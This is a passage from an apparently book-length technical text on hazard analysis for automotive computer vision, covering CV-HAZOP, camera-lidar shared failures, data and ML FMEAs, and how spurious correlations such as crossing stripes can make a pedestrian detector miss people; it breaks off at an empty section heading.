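Nobody can test every possible image, since even a 640 by 480 greyscale image can take about $10^{739{,}811}$ different forms. Zendel and colleagues therefore looked for types of difficult situation, so that a test set could include an example of each. They chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees because it works even when analysts know little about the system, and because its guide words help them think of deviations.

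A HAZOP starts from a model of the system, which in CV-HAZOP follows information from the scene to the software. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off one or more objects and reaches the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information along this path. Analysts record each hazard at the step where it first arises, even if the error appears only in the algorithm's output.

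The researchers divided this path into seven *locations*: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described the locations with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. They then applied 17 guide words to every parameter. Seven are standard HAZOP words such as "no", "less" and "part of", and the other ten concern space and time, such as "close", "faster" and "where else" (an unexpected position or direction). This gave

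$$52\times17=884$$

combinations. For each one, the experts wrote down what the deviation could mean, what would follow from it, and whether it could make the system perform worse. At least three of the paper's authors covered each location, and the analysts compared their results afterwards. The work took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final number of entries differs from the number of combinations. Three entries, slightly simplified, are:

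| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected | Reflections are larger than expected | The software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
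| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between the lenses project the outline of the aperture | A ghost image appears | The software takes the ghost image for an object |

A car could meet the second hazard beside a large shop window, where a detector might report the reflection of a pedestrian.

### Scoring test sets against the list

Zendel and colleagues tried the list out on *stereo vision*, in which software compares images from two side-by-side cameras. A near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the software can work out distance from the shift. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant to stereo vision and 552 irrelevant. They could not decide on the other 106 from test images alone. They then searched three image collections for at least one example of each relevant hazard. The two Middlebury sets show indoor scenes, and KITTI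 shows roads.

| Test set | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

As expected, KITTI contains the most hazards, since it is the largest set and came from the least controlled surroundings. But the newer Middlebury set contains far more hazards than the older one despite having slightly fewer images, so the size of a test set is a poor guide to its variety. All three sets lacked many effects of interacting light sources, the medium and the sensor. Each missing entry describes an image that developers can add.

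The percentages measure coverage of the list, which may be incomplete. The 289 entries include both indoor and outdoor hazards, so a collection of road scenes could probably never reach 100%. One example is enough to cover an entry, so a single foggy image counts as much as a thousand. A test set could cover every entry and still have an average miss rate that depends almost entirely on easy scenes.

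### How much the listed hazards hurt

Zendel and colleagues next checked whether the listed hazards make stereo vision worse. They outlined the areas of the images where hazards appeared and ran six stereo algorithms. A pixel counted as wrong if the algorithm gave no valid result or misjudged the shift between the two images by more than two pixels. They then compared error rates:

$$R=\frac{\text{error rate inside the outlined areas}}{\text{error rate over the whole image}}.$$

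Across all 18 pairings of algorithm and test set, $R$ ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, so the outlined areas were always harder than the images as a whole. To check whether small areas give unusual error rates for reasons unrelated to hazards, the researchers placed boxes of the same size at random positions. These boxes had error rates similar to those of the whole images.

The KITTI results are less reliable than the others. A laser scanner measured the true distances, but only for 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas, compared with 46% over the whole images. The scanner also has trouble with reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces, so the comparison leaves out some of the places where the cameras may have done worst. The ratio also averages over many hazards, so a harmless entry could go unnoticed among harmful ones.

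### The 2017 revision

Because the list was worded generically, analysts interpreted the same entry in considerably different ways. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore wrote a version specifically for stereo vision. They started from about 750 generic entries, discarded the irrelevant ones, agreed on a single description of what a test image must show to satisfy each of the others, and removed duplicates. They advise teams to revise such a list after first using it. The affected part of a test image should be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the picture, and its true distances should be known.

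Zendel, Honauer and colleagues' *Supplemental Material* (2017) shows the difference. Entry 125, "light source is too strong", now requires a directly lit object that is overexposed in an otherwise correctly exposed image. Entry 321 covers an object hidden so much that the software might reject the visible part as noise, which is close to what happens to the half-hidden pedestrian.

The researchers tested nine stereo algorithms on five groups of datasets and found that images containing the hazards tended to be the difficult ones. They also listed critical situations that none of the datasets contained. The approach was later applied to driving benchmarks, including WildDash, which was designed around such hazards. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) includes WildDash and both checklist papers.

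### Risks that cameras and lidar share

Carmakers often add lidar so that cars don't depend on cameras alone. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) examines the extent to which the two sensors fail under the same conditions. Because lidar supplies its own light, the researchers added the laser emitter to the model as a separate location. They also added parameters for the step that combines individual distance measurements into a point cloud. Five experts then wrote 136 lidar entries and linked each to an entry in the stereo list.

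Many of the pairs describe a weakness that both sensors share. A very dark object has no visible texture or shading in a camera image, and it may also be missing from the lidar point cloud because it returns no laser light. A highly transparent object may not show up in a camera image, and lidar measures the scenery behind it. Other pairs concern only one sensor. For example, a retro-reflector, which sends light straight back to its source, can appear surrounded by false copies in lidar data, and the table marks the stereo side "not applicable".

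The researchers then looked for shared failures in A2D2, a public collection of Audi's driving recordings. Automatic classifiers searched about 41,000 frames for three camera hazards and flagged 3,455. People checked each flagged frame and rejected 48 false alarms. In the rest, they rated how badly the lidar data had suffered:

| Camera hazard | Confirmed frames | No lidar degradation | Low | High |
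|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Underexposure | 94 | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Most of the overexposure came from bright sky, where lidar has nothing to measure anyway. Spray was far worse because it hid the road and other vehicles from both sensors, so lidar seems a better backup against glare than against spray. The figures do not show how much the camera hazards raise the risk of poor lidar data, since the researchers did not rate a comparison sample of ordinary frames. A2D2 also contains only well-lit daytime scenes, so "underexposure" here means dark objects, not night driving.

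Laboratory tests with one low-cost lidar model confirmed several entries in the hazard list. When a glass jug stood about 2.5 m away, the lidar overestimated its distance by 1.7 m on average, because many of the measurements came from the wall behind it. Retro-reflectors that faced the sensor squarely gave only a tenth of the expected points. Strong infrared lamps left gaps in the data when pointed at the lidar, but made no noticeable difference when pointed at the test object. Zendel and colleagues conclude that adding lidar cannot completely solve the problems of a camera system, which limits the protection redundancy can give.

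### Guide words for the world model

Molloy and McDermid apply guide words at a later stage, to the world model that the car's perception system produces. They look for a *hazardous internal system state*, which arises when the system's model of its surroundings or itself differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is needed because every world model is slightly out of date and has limited resolution. Whether a difference is hazardous depends on the situation. For example, a detector that misses one person in a group may do no harm if it has found the person closest to the car.

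Molloy and McDermid drop "before" and "after" from the eleven traditional guide words and add "intermittent". Applied to perception, "no" means the system fails to identify something relevant, "as well as" means it reports something that is not there, and "other than" means it assigns the wrong class. Their examples of a wrong class include a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. "Intermittent" covers objects that appear and disappear or change class from image to image, as the woman did in the records of the Tempe crash.

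An analysis starts with a scenario, including the type of road, what the system should achieve and which vehicle-level hazard could result. Analysts then apply the guide words to each piece of information that the function needs. For lane centring, Molloy and McDermid use six: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, and the current and predicted curvature of the lane. The entry for "as well as" applied to the drivable area contains:

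- **Deviation:** The system recognises the road as drivable, but also an area beside it.
- **Consequence:** On a motorway, the car may drive onto the hard shoulder or verge. In a city, it may enter a bus lane, a cycle lane or the pavement.
- **Causes:** The system interprets the camera data incorrectly, a value is out of range, or the sensor data conflict with internal data.

A segmentation network that confuses road and sidewalk when no cars are present could produce this deviation. The table would list the network's shortcut only as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", a cause that appears in all 26 lane-centring entries. Like "wrong output" in the FMEA, the phrase is correct but too general to show a developer what to change.

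The method allows for a more specific answer because its last step is to derive safety requirements, which can include the choice of training data or loss function. Molloy and McDermid leave these requirements out of their example tables, but they propose one change to training data. They recommend more scenes from less structured surroundings, with fewer straight lines and right angles, because networks can misjudge shapes much as people do in optical illusions.

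### A catalogue of road hazards from words and videos

Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, applies guide words to the road environment. The paper appears in the proceedings of the Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, which NHTSA publishes. It starts from an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary of the things found on and around roads and the relations between them. Czarnecki combines its terms with about 100 guide words, including "unsecured", "illegal", "exploding" and "out of context". One combination, "exploding manhole", describes a real hazard, since New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

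Czarnecki then searches public videos and photographs for real examples of each condition. The search also turns up conditions that nobody had thought of, which are added to the catalogue and can bring new terms into the ontology. The catalogue has reached 347 conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada.

Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first pass through the ontology, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped suggest candidates. The other 70% or so came from the recordings. This is strong evidence that guide words alone miss many hazards, although the percentage probably exaggerates the gap because some conditions are finer versions of others. For example, cutting across several lanes is one entry, and cutting across several lanes and causing a collision is another.

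People tend to upload videos of striking events, which helps Czarnecki find hazards that a test fleet might not meet in years. But this makes shortcuts harder to find, because people have little reason to post a clip in which a pedestrian crosses a quiet street away from a crossing and the driver brakes in time. Czarnecki acknowledges that most of the conditions come from scenes with human drivers and that driving automation has hazards of its own.

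### An entry for the missing crossing

In CV-HAZOP, every hazard involves a loss of information between the scene and the output. When a half-hidden pedestrian steps out where there is no crossing, she looks the same in the image as she would on a crossing, and the image correctly shows a road without stripes. The detector discards her because it treats the absence of stripes as evidence against a pedestrian.

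Zendel and colleagues explicitly use "information" to mean data with an assigned meaning, not the statistical quantity. In the statistical sense, a road without stripes could be said to offer less information, because stripes help to predict pedestrians. But that reading would lead to the wrong remedy, a clearer view of the road, when the detector needs to stop relying on the stripes.

If the light path has no place for this hazard, the remaining candidate is the "algorithm" location. It has many entries, because the experts found a meaning for every algorithm parameter under all seven standard guide words. But the paper attributes losses there to "rounding errors, integration etc.", and a detector that relies on stripes makes no processing error of this kind. The six stereo algorithms in the paper's evaluation were also hand-written, not learned from examples.

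Analysts can extend the list by giving the algorithm a new parameter, the context cues it has learned. An entry for the crossing example might be:

| Field | New entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Algorithm |
| Parameter | Learned context cue |
| Guide word | No |
| Meaning | The scene lacks something that nearly always accompanied the object in the training data |
| Consequence | The object's score falls although the view of the object is the same |
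| Hazard | The detector does not report a half-hidden pedestrian away from a crossing |
| Test image | In good light, an adult half hidden by a parked car steps into the car's path, with no crossing in view |

The last row follows the 2017 practice of stating what a test image must show. Other guide words produce related entries. "As well as" gives stripes with no pedestrian, where the detector may mistake a signpost for a person and make the car brake unnecessarily. "Part of" gives a crossing so worn that only some of its stripes remain.

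The new parameter is useful only once analysts know which cues to put into it. Besides stripes, a street scene contains kerbs, parked cars, shop fronts, shadows and many other things that could have appeared with pedestrians in the recordings. Analysts can't choose among these cues by following the light from the scene to the camera, so they have to look for candidates in the training data.

The other two methods come closer but have the same gap. Applying Molloy and McDermid's guide word "no" to a pedestrian's position gives the right deviation, and an analyst who suspected the stripes could enter them as a cause. In Czarnecki's catalogue, "out of context" is a promising guide word for shortcuts in general. The nearest condition there is "pedestrian in unusual location on road", but a driver would not consider a residential street an unusual place for a person to cross.

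### Completeness

No team can count the hazards missing from its list, but the overlap between independent teams allows an estimate. Suppose that one team finds 200 hazards and another finds 150, and that 100 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total is

$$N\approx\frac{200\times150}{100}=300,$$

while the two lists together contain 250. Several analysts covered each part of CV-HAZOP, so the authors could have made such an estimate, but the paper does not report how far their findings overlapped.

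The estimate assumes that a hazard one team overlooks is no harder than average for the other to find. This may well be false for shortcuts. If all the analysts think of hazards as things that spoil an image, they will all leave out the missing crossing. Their lists will then overlap heavily, and the estimate will make the combined list seem more complete than it is.

### Expert effort

A new parameter adds only 17 combinations to CV-HAZOP, so extending the list takes little work compared with the year it took to write. Applying it to images takes more. Zendel and colleagues looked for only one example of each hazard in each test set because marking every occurrence would have exceeded their resources. Language models can help draft entries, but Czarnecki found that vision-language models often misidentified objects or missed important cues in the videos, and so still relied on skilled people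 to annotate the videos.

Carmakers could also share a list of scene hazards, because fog and low sun affect every manufacturer's cameras. Molloy and McDermid point to civil aviation, where engineers start from established hazard lists and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for example, has main landing gear that can steer, which adds the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. A list of shortcuts would be harder to share, because one company's detector may rely on stripes and another's on bus stops, depending on what each company recorded and how it trained the network.

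### Combinations of conditions

The 347 conditions in Czarnecki's catalogue form 60,031 pairs and about 6.9 million groups of three, far too many to stage or search for one by one. The 2017 stereo guidelines recommend test images that contain only one hazard. Such images make it easier to tell what caused an error, but they would not expose the detector's failure at the crossing. The detector reports a half-hidden pedestrian on the stripes and a fully visible one away from them, so it would pass both single-hazard tests. It misses a pedestrian who is both half-hidden and away from the stripes, and only a test that combines the two conditions would show this.

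Parts of the stereo list do reflect the problem. The entry for regularly spaced light sources includes a note that the hazards depend on combinations of parameters, and the required test image has the lights lined up along the direction in which the software searches for matches.

A causal model can help analysts choose which combinations of conditions to test. They draw arrows from each condition to its effects, then look for conditions that have a common cause or lead to a common effect. In one video that Czarnecki annotated, a vehicle's tyre bursts on a motorway in Burlington, Ontario, and ten other hazardous conditions appear within 3.6 seconds. The burst tyre causes both a cloud of dust and a loss of control, so it makes sense to test whether a system can track a swerving vehicle through dust.

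In the crossing example, one arrow leads from the parked car to a weaker view of the body, and a second leads from that weaker view to a lower detection score. A third leads from the missing stripes to the same score. Because both conditions affect the score, an analyst would know to test them together. But an analyst who considers only how light reaches the camera has no reason to draw the arrow from the stripes.

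## Building hazard lists from the dataset and the training process

In a dataset, the share of pedestrians who are on crossings depends on decisions about which routes to drive, which clips to keep and how to label them. Several groups of engineers have therefore moved hazard analysis from the scene to the data. They look for deviations in the recordings or in a step of the training process.

A scene-based list includes one test image of a person stepping out where there is no crossing. The usual test data in the worked example has 200 such people among its 2,000 pedestrians, and an analyst can ask why there are so few and who could have recorded more.

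ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety analysis of each dataset, but a dataset can pass careful checks and still contain a spurious correlation. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) work through example requirements at the chipmaker Qualcomm. One requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. Another allows at most 70% of an annotated pedestrian to be hidden. A large, well-labelled dataset showing pedestrians only on crossings would pass both, because neither requirement covers which features appear together. The paper lists spurious correlations in a table of verification and validation challenges, but not in its hazard analysis.

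### Analysing the data before anyone collects it

Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023) adapt FMEA to datasets in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*. They write about aircraft, with funding from a US Army aviation and missile centre. In conventional flight software, engineers derive the code from detailed requirements. Training removes that step, so Carter and colleagues argue that data assurance has to partly make up for its loss.

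A *data FMEA* has a row for each attribute or source of the data, just as a component FMEA has a row for each lens or cable. Analysts start from the hazard assessment of the whole system, the requirements for the data, and the plan for obtaining it, which can include the reason for each kind of recording. They do this before collection begins because changing a dataset later is expensive. If gaps remain at the end, the developers report them to the certification authority.

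The sample entries come from CV-HAZOP, whose list had by then grown to 1,469 entries. Carter and colleagues would add to each entry the expected effect on the trained network and eventually, if data are available, its probability. An entry for the braking system might read: "no recordings of pedestrians without a crossing in view; detector misses people away from crossings".

That row would reveal a complete gap, but the example dataset has none, since one in ten recorded pedestrians is away from a crossing. More representative data would not necessarily help either. If 90% of pedestrians in the whole ODD are on crossings, a representative dataset has the same proportion, and a model trained on it learns the same shortcut.

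A correlation also involves two attributes, whereas an FMEA typically considers one failure at a time. Abbaspour and colleagues list missed interactions among FMEA's limitations. Carter and colleagues recommend statistical checks once the data exist. One of these, clustering to find redundant features, could reveal attributes that nearly always occur together, but they use the checks to show that the data cover the ODD. The link between crossings and pedestrians would therefore not appear in the FMEA unless an analyst added a row for the pair.

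### Guide words for the learning process

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, apply HAZOP to the steps that produce a network as well as to the finished system. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and a learned detector. A team of specialists divides a diagram of the workflow into three levels. The system level includes the user, the hardware and data transmission. The life-cycle level includes data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings and deployment. The inner level contains functional blocks of the network, such as the layers that extract features.

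The team then applies guide words to each part. Some familiar words get new meanings. "Less", for example, refers to the amount of data instead of the volume of a liquid. The researchers also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). Three of their entries, slightly simplified, are:

| Part of the process | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
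|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Sanity check of the labels |
| Data collection | Attack | Data poisoning | Someone contaminates the data | Check where the data came from |
| Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable training setting | Use explanation methods to locate the problem |

A *latent hazard* is a flaw in development that cannot directly cause an accident. To connect it to the vehicle's behaviour, the team looks for related guide words at different levels. For example, the team may link "no localisation" in the life cycle to "no action" in the system.

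None of the new guide words covers two things that occur together too often. An analyst could stretch the traditional "as well as" to describe recordings that contain pedestrians as well as crossings, but would probably need to suspect the crossings already. A new guide word, "always with", would be more useful. A team applying it to data collection would ask what pedestrians nearly always appear with in the recordings. The column for latent hazards could also mislead the team, because all the published labelling entries give "low prediction accuracy" as the result, but the detector that relies on stripes misses only 2% of pedestrians in its usual test set.

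### The ML FMEA

Manufacturers use *process FMEA* to find what can go wrong at each step of production, rather than in the finished part. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the training of a network. Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks and says it is moving towards commercial operation (Torc, 2026). The sixth works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The authors therefore know the work first-hand, but Torc also has an interest in a method that can help convince safety reviewers.

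The ML FMEA divides the work into eleven steps. Its template already contains possible failures and suggested practices for them, such as:

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Wrong priorities lead to a biased model | Involve domain experts |
| 2. Collect data | Data are incomplete or insufficient | Sample varied scenes, including rare ones |
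| 3. Ingest data | Imported data are incomplete or inaccurate | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Check automatically for outliers and duplicates |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| 6. Train model | Model overfits or underfits | Test on several subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant features reduce accuracy | Remove those features |
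| 8. Analyse model | One metric gives an incomplete picture | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Declining performance goes unnoticed | Monitor the model and keep logs |
| 10. Validate model | Unrepresentative test data give false confidence | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance drifts after release | Collect outcomes and check for drift |

Engineers and other people involved in the process then rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection. The product is the *risk priority number*:

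$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D.$$

Each rating commonly runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect. The team deals with the highest numbers first. It also records a recommended action and an owner for each row, so that someone is responsible for a flaw that may have arisen long before testing.

Several rows apply to the crossing example. Poor priorities in the data requests could have sent the fleet mainly to streets with crossings, and relying on the average miss rate would have hidden the result. But the correlation itself has no row of its own and falls under "biased or incorrect models". The advice to remove irrelevant features is also hard to apply, because a camera network has no separate input for stripes that an engineer could delete.

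Some of the suggested practices do not remove the failures they are listed with. For inadequate feature engineering, the paper recommends documenting the transformations applied to the data. That could help someone find the flaw later, but the features would still be inadequate. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the template as a checklist, and a team that did so could mark such a row complete without having reduced the risk.

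### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, take a different approach, with no guide words or scores. They describe general *safety concerns*, each of which is a source of functional insufficiencies in a network. After discussions with safety experts, they expanded an earlier list of nine to fourteen, in four categories:

| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | An ODD that nobody can specify fully; insufficient coverage of it; changes over time |
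| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; data biases; mismatch between recorded and operating conditions |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of design decisions; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensible reasoning |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

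Building a hazard list starts with the system's intended use and the network's task, such as detecting pedestrians in cities. Each entry describes a problem in a few paragraphs, with examples. Each project chooses its own remedy, because the remedy depends on the system. The list's categories help divide the work among system, data, machine-learning, test and safety engineers.

This list comes closest to naming the shortcut, but it splits it among several concerns. "Data biases" covers effects of the team's own choices, such as where it records. "Brittleness" includes sensitivity to context, as when a network labels a monkey as a person after someone pastes a guitar over the animal. The concern about metrics covers the average that hides the misses. Abrecht and colleagues accept such overlaps because one remedy can then address several concerns. But a data engineer might look for rare groups,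 and a machine-learning engineer might test the network with noisy images, without either comparing how well the network detects pedestrians on and off crossings.

A longer list may not solve this problem. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 hazards for AI systems in general and tags each with the stages of development it affects, but none is a spurious correlation. "Discriminative data bias" concerns unfair treatment of groups of people, and "insufficient data representation" concerns differences between training and operational data, so neither would lead an analyst to the stripes.

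### A complete entry for the crossing

A useful entry has to name both sides of the correlation and the place where it stops holding. It can take the process step and the owner from the ML FMEA, and the connection to a vehicle-level hazard from Carter and colleagues. With the figures from the worked example and an invented history of the recordings, the result is:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collection step | Data requests: planners asked for busy streets, so the fleet mostly recorded people at marked crossings |
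| Correlated attributes | The label "pedestrian" and a crossing in view |
| Strength of the link | A crossing is present for 90% of pedestrians and 10% of other candidate regions |
| Where in the ODD it breaks | Streets without crossings, especially beside parked cars |
| Resulting misperception | The detector does not report a half-hidden pedestrian |
| Vehicle behaviour | The car brakes late or not at all |
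| Evidence | Miss rate of 20% away from crossings and 0% on them; the same weak view scores 0.12 without stripes and 0.92 with them |
| Countermeasure | Record more pedestrians away from crossings; weight a miss at least eight times as heavily as a false alarm; measure both errors again |
| Owner | Head of perception, who can change both the recordings and the training |

The choice of countermeasure depends on how the 90% arose during collection. If the planners' request produced it, a different request can change it. If people in the city mainly cross at crossings, the fleet would have to seek out the exceptions. If the software saves clips only when a car slows for a crossing, engineers would have to change that rule.

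The field for where a correlation stops holding keeps the list from filling up with harmless ones. For the shuttle on a fenced route, the team could write "nowhere" and close the entry, but would have to reopen it if the company later moved the shuttle onto ordinary streets.

The entry takes its severity from "no braking for a pedestrian" in the HARA, so the data team does not have to guess how badly a missed pedestrian could be injured.

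Evidence belongs in a separate field because a strong link in the data does not prove that the network uses it. Until someone has tested the network, the field should read "none yet". The test recordings need to be independent of the training data. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) lists overlapping frames, correlated scenes and metadata patterns among the ways information can leak between the two.

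Filling in the entry also produces labels that engineers can use later, because comparing the two miss rates requires recording whether each pedestrian had a crossing in view. Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations need such group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that developers already have them, but developers would have them for the correlations on the list.

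### The same template for a camera's position

The template also works when neither attribute is an object, as with van Dijk and de Croon's depth network, which judged distance by an obstacle's vertical position in the image. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, an entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collection step | Data collection: every recording car had the same camera mounting |
| Correlated attributes | Distance to an obstacle and the height in the image at which it meets the road |
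| Strength of the link | Almost exact on flat roads, because camera height and pitch hardly vary |
| Where in the ODD it breaks | Hard braking, heavy loads, slopes, and car models with a different mounting |
| Resulting misperception | With the camera tipped down by one degree, an obstacle at 30 m appears to be at about 33 m |
| Vehicle behaviour | The car brakes too late or too gently |
| Evidence | In published tests, a network corrected for only 60% to 71% of a change in pitch; tests of this network still to come |
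| Countermeasure | Record with several camera heights and angles, or give the network the measured camera position |
| Owner | Engineer responsible for mounting the sensors |

To describe the strength here, a team could record the range of camera heights and angles in the data rather than a pair of percentages, since both attributes vary continuously. The figure of 33 m is based on the assumption that the network corrects for 71% of the change in pitch, so the team would need to replace it with a measurement from its own network.

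This entry has a different owner because the correlation can break without any change to the data or the network. If the company fits the same software to a taller van, the sensor engineer knows about the new mounting, but the data team may not. In the list from Abrecht and colleagues, this entry belongs under mismatch between recorded and operating conditions. They add that data from several mounting positions can be useful if engineers use it carefully, since it varies the training data naturally and lets them test robustness.

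### Guessed ratings and multiplied scores

The ML FMEA's scores depend heavily on what the team already suspects. Suppose engineers rate the crossing shortcut 10 for severity and 4 for occurrence. If they trust the low average miss rate, they may assume their tests would reveal any serious problem and rate detection 3, for a score of 120. If they realise that the usual test cannot reveal a shortcut, they may rate detection 9, which triples the score to 360 for the same detector and data.

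Multiplying the ratings causes a further problem. The ratings are *ordinal*: they put failures in order but do not measure the distance between them, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. For example, a delay in updating the labels that is rated 5 on all three scales scores 125, which puts it ahead of the potentially fatal shortcut at 120. Squaring each severity rating leaves the order of severities unchanged, but the shortcut then scores $100\times4\times3=1{,}200$ and the delay $25\times5\times5=625$, so the ranking reverses.

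Schmitt and colleagues keep the standard score because safety professionals already know how to read it. They present the method as one part of a safety case and use the score to direct attention to the riskiest steps. Torc also argues that existing standards stress managing risk but offer few practical tools for it. These are good reasons for having the table, since a reviewer can challenge a visible row even if its numbers are rough, but weaker reasons for using the score to decide which failure to fix first.

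A correlation entry needs less guesswork. The severity comes from the HARA, the strength of the correlation from the labelled data, and the miss rates from tests. Carter and colleagues also wait for data before assigning probabilities. The team still has to estimate how often cars will encounter situations where the correlation fails, but it can keep that estimate in its own column instead of multiplying it into a single score. A potentially fatal failure then stays near the top of the list even if its other ratings are low.

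### Generic entries

Many published entries are so broad that they apply to almost any network. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply both a HARA and a security analysis to five general weaknesses. One hazard is failure to detect objects in unseen conditions. In the security analysis, "unseen object causes model failure" is rated high impact and medium feasibility, and therefore high risk. The suggested remedies include more varied training data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. A pedestrian away from a crossing is neither an unseen object nor an unfamiliar input, so a team could follow this advice and leave the shortcut in place.

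Proponents of generic lists have a reasonable defence. Abrecht and colleagues point out that different projects can share a description of a problem even when they need different remedies. Schnitzer and colleagues have experts filter the list for each application. For example, for a network that detects faults in a power grid, they ruled out discrimination against groups of people because the data contained only voltages and currents. Schmitt and colleagues also expect teams to adapt their template.

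Generic entries work well as headings if the team must write specific entries under them. Under "Data biases", the team should name pairs, such as pedestrians and crossings, or explain why it found none. Otherwise, the heading can stay on the list for years without anyone knowing which recordings to change.

### Evidence and effort

There is little evidence that any of these lists prevents failures. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a proof of concept to show the benefits of using the ML FMEA. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the host said that the authors welcomed feedback and saw the template as part of a larger discussion. Qi, Conmy and colleagues tried their method on one underwater vehicle, and Carter and colleagues illustrated theirs with entries from an existing list. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated their process in four hours of interviews with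 the power-grid project's lead data scientist and domain expert. A German research project used the original safety concerns to structure a safety argument and develop countermeasures. This shows that engineers found the concerns useful, but not that their networks failed less often.

Researchers could test the method directly by planting known correlations in several driving datasets and giving the datasets to independent teams, some with a list and some without. They could then count how many of these correlations each team found and how long it took. The result would support the method only if the teams with a list found more of the correlations, rather than just writing more entries.

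*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that makers of products with learned components rarely adopt FMEA or STPA. Two key obstacles it names are that the analysis is slow and that it depends on experienced safety engineers. The paper proposes that language models do part of an adapted STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. Language models may be better suited to drafting entries than to rating them, as they were in the HARA test by Wu and colleagues.

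Ordinary software can also help list correlations. If a dataset has ten object classes and thirty recorded attributes of the surroundings, there are 300 pairs of class and attribute. A program can calculate how strongly each pair is correlated, and engineers can then decide where the strong correlations could fail to hold. The program can check only recorded attributes. If the labels do not include whether a crossing was in view, it will miss any correlation between pedestrians and crossings.

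## Testing for correlations that no list contains

Analysts can apply every guide word and still miss crossing stripes. Lists of unusual situations can also fail to match the data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one published classification counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

Developers can look for candidate correlations in the data and the network's behavior instead of working from a list. They can count which features occur together, search the test results for groups with many errors, change one feature of a scene and run the network again, or map which parts of an image influenced the output.

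### Attribute audits

In an attribute audit, engineers label each object or scene with features such as "night", "half hidden" or "crossing in view" and count how often each pair occurs together. They can then rank the pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the measure that Zlotnikov and colleagues used for objects and backgrounds. In the worked example, 20% of candidate regions contain a pedestrian, 26% have a crossing and 18% have both, so

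$$\mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\ln\dfrac{0.18}{0.20\times0.26}}{-\ln 0.18}\approx0.72.$$

The maximum is 1, so this pair would probably rank high on any list of correlations.

A coverage check would not flag it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses *k-projection coverage*, which measures how many combinations of $k$ attribute values appear in a dataset at all. The test set in the worked example includes 200 pedestrians away from crossings, so that combination counts as covered. The measure is better suited to finding combinations with no examples. Engineers can also use it to choose what to record next, though they have to discard improbable combinations such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

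Sahu and Carlan combined this measure with other data checks to enlarge the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track segmenter. Both networks did worse on the enlarged sets. The procedure favours new test data that lowers performance, so the result confirms that the original sets lacked difficult cases but does not show that such cases are common on the road.

Labelling takes the most effort in an audit. Zlotnikov and colleagues avoided it by running a detector that accepts object names as text on a large collection of scene photographs. The resulting NPMI values correlated at 0.68 to 0.78 with those from the five detectors they were testing. A carmaker could process its own recordings the same way, but the audit would still miss any attribute that nobody had named. A high NPMI value would also only be a reason to test the network.

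### Combinations and sample sizes

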